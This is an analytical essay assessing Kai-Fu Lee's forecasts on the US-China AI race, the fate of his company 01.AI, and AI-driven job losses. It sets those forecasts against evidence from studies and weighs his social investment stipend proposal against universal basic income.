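Tests give similar estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI found that, since 2023, Chinese developers have taken an average of seven months to match an American score on its index, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, CAISI estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI also found a gap of only four months for 2026, but that was between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, regardless of country.

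Some estimates measure the gap in performance rather than in time. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, especially when the leading models are near the top of a test. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that its successor matched one closed American model within 93 days but was still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on another index.

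The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the leading models on cyber tasks in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government researchers. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released.

The best single estimate of China's lag behind the United States is probably seven or eight months. By the standards of 2018, that is close enough to count as catching up, though not overtaking. The gap may not keep shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one).

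### What happened to 01.AI

Lee founded 01.AI in March 2023 to build large language models in China because he feared that Chinese businesses would otherwise be cut off from the technology. The company raised about $300 million from Alibaba and others and reached a valuation of $1 billion.

Within two years, 01.AI left the race to build the largest models. Its retreat began in mid-December 2024, when it told the teams that trained its models and ran its computing systems that they would be reassigned. Many of those employees went to Alibaba. This was more than a month before DeepSeek released R1, although people often attribute the retreat to DeepSeek. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* (2025), Lee said that only technology giants could afford to train super-large models and that 01.AI would not train anything larger than its existing model, Yi-Lightning.

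DeepSeek turned this partial retreat into a full one. Chinese chief executives began asking for its models in late January, and Lee made them his company's "primary bet". He told the South China Morning Post that a company needed hundreds of millions of users to justify training a model from scratch. He thought Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek could justify it, and ByteDance just about could. In March 2025 he expected three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance) and four American ones (xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) to dominate, according to TechNode (2025). His list left out Moonshot and Z.ai, which by the summer of 2026 were making some of the world's strongest open-weight models.

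01.AI now adapts DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM for business customers. It earns about half its revenue outside China and plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. This partly supports the book, because it shows that a company without a leading laboratory can build a business on methods others have published. But 01.AI had an experienced founder and well-known investors. It also gave up building large models because of the cost of compute, which the book hardly treats as a deciding factor.

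### Entrepreneurs and the state

Competition among Chinese model developers resembles the competition among group-buying sites that produced Meituan. Lee counts nearly a thousand language models in China. When DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, Alibaba, ByteDance and others followed within weeks. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. A Chinese developer can fail, as 01.AI did at the frontier, without setting China back much.

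DeepSeek does not fit Lee's description of Chinese entrepreneurs well. In November 2026 Lee said that Chinese companies were "born to make money" and that it was reasonable to doubt China's ability to make breakthroughs. But DeepSeek produced its best-known work under unusually little pressure to make money. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money running a hedge fund, funded the company himself and took no outside investment until June 2026. He put research before products and published many of the methods.

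The state has helped in some of the ways Lee described. According to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026), investors backed by Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed in October 2026 to put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, which will move its headquarters to Linping. The book would lead one to expect cities to compete for companies with public money.

The book's description of Chinese officials as permissive has proved less accurate. Beijing stopped the payments company Ant's share sale in late 2020 and then fined several internet firms, including Lee's favourite example, Meituan, which it fined 3.4 billion yuan. Since 2023 companies have also needed official approval before offering a language model to the public.

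The central government now also seeks more direct influence. When DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in June 2026, commercial investors agreed not to sell their shares for five years and got no voting rights, while a national AI fund got voting rights and was exempt from the ban on selling, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026). Lee says market competition, not a government campaign, led Chinese companies to open their models. That is plausible for DeepSeek, because it started giving its models away long before the state fund invested.

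### Does China spread technology well?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees with Lee that using a technology matters more than inventing it, but disagrees about which country is better at using it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gain lasting power by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through many industries. Germany led in chemicals around 1900, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, put machines to use across its economy and pulled ahead.

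Ding thinks observers overrate China because they judge it by its inventions and consumer apps. In a 2023 paper on what he calls China's diffusion deficit, he separated the Global Innovation Index's measures of creating technology from its measures of adopting it. China's average rank was around 14th on the first group and around 47th on the second. Mobile payments had spread very quickly, but businesses had been slow to take up cloud computing and industrial software. This matters for Lee's argument because much of his evidence for Chinese implementation came from consumer apps for food delivery, taxis and shared bicycles.

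There are good reasons to think China is adopting AI and robots widely. Chinese factories installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and by 2023 they had more robots per worker than German or American factories. In a 2024 survey for the software company SAS, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. In 2025 China's State Council set a target of 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Free models also remove one cost of adoption.

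The survey also gives Ding some support, because 24 per cent of American organisations had fully implemented the technology, compared with 19 per cent of Chinese ones. A company can easily say it uses AI, and a government target doesn't show what has been achieved. Ding's argument looks weakest for factories and strongest for offices, where low spending on software has held China back in business AI and where language models have so far had most of their effect.

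### Two countries or many?

Lee's duopoly thesis was that most of the profits and power from AI would go to a few companies in China and the United States. He reasoned that more data makes a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data, and that the profits then pay for the best researchers. He drew on a forecast by the accountants PwC that AI would add about $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with the two countries getting roughly two-thirds of it. He thought Europe had talent but lacked venture capital and large groups of users, and that poorer countries risked becoming dependent on foreign companies for essential services. In 2019 he predicted that within about five years half the world would use mostly American software and the other half mostly Chinese.

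That division had not happened by 2024, when most people outside China still relied largely on American operating systems and apps. But nearly all the leading model developers are in the two countries Lee named. The main European exception is Mistral in Paris, which investors valued at €11.7 billion in September 2025. A share sale the next month valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

Profits have spread more widely than Lee expected because computing power became so important. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and had revenue of about $122 billion in 2025. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory used with these chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. These companies lead because of manufacturing skill built up over decades, which a company can't gain by collecting user data.

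Open-weight models also weaken the argument about dependence. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages based on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier ones on Meta's Llama. If Alibaba stopped publishing, Singapore could keep the version it has but would miss later improvements. Running the best models is still expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is more than seven Nvidia B200 chips can hold. A poor country may therefore rent an open model from a foreign data centre, which would leave it dependent on foreign hardware.

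Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones, and that the gap was widening. It also found that DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. DeepSeek's popularity there partly supports Lee's comparison with Android, but using a free chatbot does not give a country an AI industry.

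Lee's bleakest forecast for developing countries was that they would no longer be able to grow richer as Japan, South Korea and then China did, by making goods with cheap labour and moving on to more advanced ones. If robots do the work, low wages no longer attract factories, and owners may prefer to build near their customers.

This has not happened on a large scale. Vietnam, which has followed the older route, increased its exports by about 17 per cent in 2025, to some $475 billion. The economist Dani Rodrik showed in 2016 that many other poor countries were losing factory jobs at lower incomes than earlier industrialisers had, but that trend began long before deep learning. China's robots could make the trend worse by keeping work in China that would otherwise have moved to cheaper countries.

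Language models threaten another route to economic development, which Lee's argument about factories did not cover. India and the Philippines earn large sums from software, call centres and office work for foreign companies, and AI can already do a good deal of this work. The Philippine outsourcing industry still employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, more than the year before.

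## Job losses, compassionate work and the social investment stipend

Lee expected AI to take jobs in rich countries too, and he thought job losses mattered more than whether China or the United States came out ahead. IEEE Spectrum quotes him calling them the "real AI crisis".

### What Lee forecast

Lee's most careful forecast is in the book. In *Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, an article adapted from it, he writes that within ten to twenty years it will be technically possible to automate 40 to 50 per cent of jobs in the United States. He doesn't expect unemployment to go that high, because regulation, social friction and inertia will slow the losses, and new jobs will replace some of those lost. He puts the net unemployment caused by AI at 20 to 25 per cent, or perhaps 10 to 20. Even that would be a disaster. American unemployment peaked at 24.9 per cent in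 1933, during the Great Depression, according to Strategic Finance's *A New AI Social Contract*.

In an essay for Quartz, Lee added that actual job losses might come a decade after AI became capable of the work. During the pandemic, in *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch*, he predicted that AI would reach that capability in 2033.

Outside the book, Lee often dropped the distinction between what AI could do and what would happen to jobs. He told CNBC in 2017 that AI would probably replace half of human jobs, and later put the timeframe at ten years, as Ma (2024) recounts in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, he wrote that roughly half of all jobs would disappear in the next decade. But he told IEEE Spectrum that about half the world's jobs were in danger and that whether this would take 15, 20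 or 30 years was debatable. By January 2019 his estimate was 40 per cent of the world's jobs in 15 years, according to Reisinger (2019) in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*.

In March 2024 an interviewer asked Lee whether his 2027 date still held, and he called the forecast "uncannily accurate". He said this was because everybody else had come to accept his predicted pace since generative AI arrived. Such a change in opinion is little evidence about jobs themselves.

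### Where the 40 to 50 per cent comes from

Lee started from other people's estimates of automation risk. In 2013 Frey and Osborne asked experts to judge whether machines could do 70 occupations, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702. They concluded that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk. Economists writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected that people with the same job title do different things, some of them hard to automate. They used a survey of individual workers' tasks and got 9 per cent. PwC applied a different statistical model to much the same kind of data and got 38 per cent by the early 2030s.

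Lee chose PwC's figure of 38 per cent over the OECD's 9 per cent, noting that PwC's was based on tasks. But the OECD's figure was also based on tasks, so this is no reason to prefer PwC's.

He then added about 10 per cent for jobs lost to competition from companies that use AI to do without certain workers. He thought economists had missed these losses. A machine can't do everything a news editor does, but the Chinese news app Toutiao never needed editors, because an algorithm picks stories for each reader. Toutiao lays nobody off, yet its rivals must cut staff or lose business. The studies do miss this, and an investor is well placed to notice it. But the 10 per cent is Lee's guess, and it may count some jobs twice. A loan officer's job could be counted once as lost to software her bank buys and again as lost to an online lender that employs no loan officers. Lee also doesn't derive his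 estimate that slow adoption and new jobs might halve the losses.

### The risk-of-replacement charts

In *Is Your Job AI-Proof?*, anayanapalli describes two charts on which Lee sorts jobs, one for cognitive work and one for physical work. The vertical axis on both runs from asocial to highly social. On the cognitive chart, the horizontal axis runs from routine optimisation to creativity or strategy. On the physical chart, it runs from simple movements in a structured place to dexterous work in an unpredictable one.

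| Quadrant | Social contact | Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Zone | Low | Routine or structured | Radiologist, basic translator, truck driver |
| Human Veneer | High | Routine or structured | Schoolteacher, bartender |
| Slow Creep | Low | Creative or dexterous | Scientist, plumber |
| Safe Zone | High | Creative or dexterous | Psychiatrist, hairdresser |

In the Human Veneer, AI does the analysis and a person deals with the customer. In the Slow Creep, AI takes over gradually as it improves.

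Radiologists have done much better than the chart implies. In his TED talk, *How AI can save our humanity* (2018), Lee said AI would gradually replace them over 15 years. AI now reads many kinds of scan well, and US regulators have cleared hundreds of radiology products. Yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and average pay was about $520,000. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, and when scans become quicker to read, doctors can order more of them. According to the Computer History Museum, Lee did foresee one obstacle, which was that hospitals would worry about who would be liable for a machine's mistakes.

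Lee's forecast was more accurate for translators. Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translators' jobs grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more such jobs between 2010 and 2023. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI.

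The United States had about 2.2 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2024, up from about 2 million in 2018. The company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but soon put a person back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Lee said in 2019 that drivers' jobs would last another 15 to 25 years, so he could still be right. Hairdressers look as safe as he thought, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their numbers will grow by about 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034.

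Scientists are the hardest case for the charts. Their work is creative but fairly solitary, which puts them in the Slow Creep. Lee went further elsewhere. WBUR (2018) quotes him listing scientists, storytellers and artists among the jobs AI cannot do, and at TED he said creative jobs were protected because AI "can optimize but not create". AI has since solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at medal level. Mathematics is creative, but computers can check proofs, so a model can practise on problems and learn from its successes. How easily someone can check the result may therefore predict AI's progress better than how creative the work is. Laboratory scientists have more protection because somebody still has to run the experiment.

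Commercial writers and illustrators had little time to adjust. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied an online freelance market and found that advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to those for jobs that depend more on manual skills. Image generators reduced advertisements for image work by 17 per cent. Before the book came out, Lee had suggested to Quartz that some people should switch to the humanities and the arts because beauty was hard for AI to replicate.

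Lee has changed some of this advice. In 2024 he expected white-collar jobs to disappear faster than blue-collar ones. In August 2026, according to Beijing Daily, he recommended manual trades such as plumbing and air conditioner repair, because robots were less capable than AI models and each repair is different.

### What has happened to jobs so far

American employment looks nothing like the 2027 forecast. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.0 per cent. Unemployment was 3.7 per cent when the book came out. Hiring has been weak, with an average gain of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, but the economist Dean Baker says in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that even slower growth is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is near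 zero. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of adults working or looking for work has fallen from 62.7 to 61.8 per cent since September 2018, though an ageing population would have lowered it anyway.

Young workers may be losing out even so. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford published a study of records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do, with software development and customer service near the top. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Two Harvard researchers, Lichtinger and Hosseini, found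 a similar pattern across 285,000 American firms. Firms that adopted generative AI ended up with fewer junior staff, mainly because they hired fewer.

Other studies have found very little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Using chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the economists could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, although they saw tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people.

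These results are compatible. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose a good deal of work without much effect on the national figures. The Danish records also stop in 2024, before AI agents could take on long tasks. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology firms may explain some of the American decline, but they are unlikely to have hurt only the youngest workers in these occupations.

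For Lee's 2027 forecast to come true, about 80 million American jobs would have to disappear in little more than a year. That forecast has failed, whatever he thought of it in 2024. The book's forecast has held up much better, because it concerns what AI can do between 2028 and 2038. AI can already do a large part of many office jobs, so the half of the forecast about office work looks more plausible than it did in 2018. The other half depends mostly on robots. Current unemployment can't show whether the book's forecast is right, because Lee allowed for a long delay between AI being able to do a job and people losing it.

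### Is this revolution too fast?

Lee argues that AI will give people about one generation to invent new work, whereas steam and electricity, which ended some jobs and eventually created more, gave them a century or longer. According to the Computer History Museum, he expected unemployment to take 20 to 25 years to level off and many of the more interesting new jobs to take 30 to 40 years to appear. At TED, he also argued that the assembly line had split a craftsman's job into several simpler ones, while AI replaces the people on the line altogether.

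One reply is that technologies spread slowly even when they work. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues this from past technological revolutions. Electricity is Lee's favourite comparison, but factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Companies adopting software don't have to rearrange their buildings, but they still have to change who does what and decide who is responsible when the software goes wrong.

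Economists also doubt that new work will appear so slowly. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had types of jobs that did not exist in 1940. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor argues that AI could help more people make decisions now reserved for elite experts such as doctors. Lee has a similar hope for medicine. He told IEEE Spectrum that carers with about four years' training could work with an AI that makes the diagnosis.

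The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the whole dispute over AI and jobs to disagreement about how fast AI will spread and how strongly it will create jobs. Those it calls "alarmed", including the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years and new jobs to lag behind. The "patient", including Daron Acemoglu, expect this to take longer and workers to move into tasks such as supervising AI.

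Korinek's side has a stronger argument than the speed of change, which is that new jobs help only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI. In 2018 Lee thought AI would stay narrow, so there would always be other work for people to move into. But a general system might learn the new jobs as quickly as the people who had lost the old ones.

### Lee's illness and his alternative to a basic income

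In September 2013 doctors diagnosed Lee with stage-four lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. He had been obsessed with work for most of his life. In December 1991, while his wife was in labour, he planned to leave the hospital to present to Apple's chief executive if the baby did not arrive within the hour. The baby was born in time. During chemotherapy he read Bronnie Ware's book about the regrets of dying people, none of whom wished they had worked harder.

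Lee recovered and came to think that the industrial age had taught people to measure their worth by their jobs. If so, people who lost their jobs to AI would lose a sense of purpose as well as an income. He thought the answer was love, which he believed only people could give.

This is why he rejects universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every adult. In an essay excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Artificial intelligence will result in loss of jobs* (2018), he calls it an "economic painkiller". Elsewhere he argued that Silicon Valley's leaders imagined other people would use the money to start a company, as they themselves would. He thought most displaced workers would instead train for another job that AI was about to take.

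Lee proposes a social investment stipend instead, a respectable government salary for people who do care work, community service or education. Looking after an elderly parent or teaching one's own children at home could become a career. McGregor notes in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’* that Lee would pay for this with heavy taxes on the companies and individuals that AI makes rich. A year earlier, in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Lee had supported a conditional basic income for people in financial need who either trained for work or volunteered.

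In *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, Lee suggests that jobs built on love and empathy could replace many, if not all, of the half of jobs that automation would take. That would require far more of these jobs than exist now. The United States has only about four million home health and personal care aides, even though this is one of its largest occupations.

### Does money replace purpose?

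The best evidence for Lee's view comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. In a study of 745 Rohingya refugees, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly gave some people paid work for two months and others a similar amount of money without the work. Those with jobs had better mental health, while the money alone made little difference. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. The refugees had almost nothing else to do, so the effect may be smaller where people have more freedom.

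Trials of unconditional payments don't show the collapse into depression that Lee feared. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. Recipients reported less depression and more satisfaction with life than a comparison group. They also worked about six days more in the second year, though another reform makes it unclear how much of that difference was due to the payments. In the United States, OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who got $50 a month, and the early improvement in their mental health faded after the first year.

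The money did no great harm to recipients' sense of purpose, and in America it didn't lastingly improve their mental health. But the payments were temporary and most people around the recipients still had jobs, so both trials are weak evidence about a society in which half the work has gone.

### Cost, conditions and pay

A stipend would probably be cheaper than a UBI. If a tenth of the American labour force, about 17 million people, took a stipend of $40,000, it would cost $680 billion a year, compared with about $2.7 trillion for giving every adult $10,000. At Lee's higher estimate of 25 per cent unemployment, the stipend would cost $1.7 trillion. Either amount is more than the roughly $450 billion that the federal corporate income tax raised in 2025. OpenAI was still losing money that year, so the taxes to fund a stipend would have to fall on companies that use AI profitably as well as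 those that make it. Lee conceded in 2017 that most countries would lack the AI profits to tax and might depend on American or Chinese welfare payments.

According to a passage quoted in a NetGalley review, Lee wants the stipend to be conditional so that it reminds people that efforts from all across society made this wealth possible. However, an official would have to decide whether a poet or a political campaigner qualified, and check that a daughter really was looking after her father. Such checks can do harm. In 2018 Arkansas required some people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for those on low incomes, to report that they were working or volunteering. More than 18,000 lost their cover, and researchers found no increase in employment. Most of those subject to the rule had already met it or qualified for an exemption. The risk of such harm is the strongest practical argument for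 unconditional payments, which also let people judge for themselves what is worth doing.

Care work pays badly now, and Lee agrees that society undervalues it. *Love And Compassion Will Save Us When AI Takes Our Jobs*, an article on the website of Lee's own firm, Sinovation Ventures, objects that the jobs he recommends often lack benefits such as health insurance, and argues that he should therefore combine them with a UBI. The median American care aide earned $34,900 in 2024, so a stipend of $40,000 would force employers to raise wages or lose staff. That might be a good thing, but it would make care more expensive.

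Payment might also spoil some of the kindness. In a Swedish experiment, offering women about $7 cut the share willing to become blood donors from 52 to 30 per cent. Nurses and teachers show that people can be paid and still care, but they chose their work. Someone who visits the dying only to keep an income may give them little comfort.

### Comfort from machines

Lee's plan also assumes that people will want compassion from other people. In 2024 he said that AI could fake compassion but that nobody would accept the fake for at least 50 years, which already looks wrong. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about a third of the users had discussed something important with one instead of a person. In a Dartmouth trial with 210 adults, symptoms fell by about half on average among people with depression who used a therapy chatbot,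 much more than in a waiting-list group. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

People still value replies from humans more. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues found that people judged AI-written replies more empathetic when told that a person had written them. Some participants also preferred waiting for a human reply to getting an AI one immediately. This supports a weaker version of Lee's claim, in which human attention is worth paying extra for but many people settle for cheaper attention from AI.

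Some care workers are also protected because a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as lifting an old man out of the bath. Lee wrote in 2018 that robots lacked the delicate dexterity to look after an elderly person or an infant. If robots gain that dexterity, the number of care jobs will depend much more on what families or governments will pay for a human carer.
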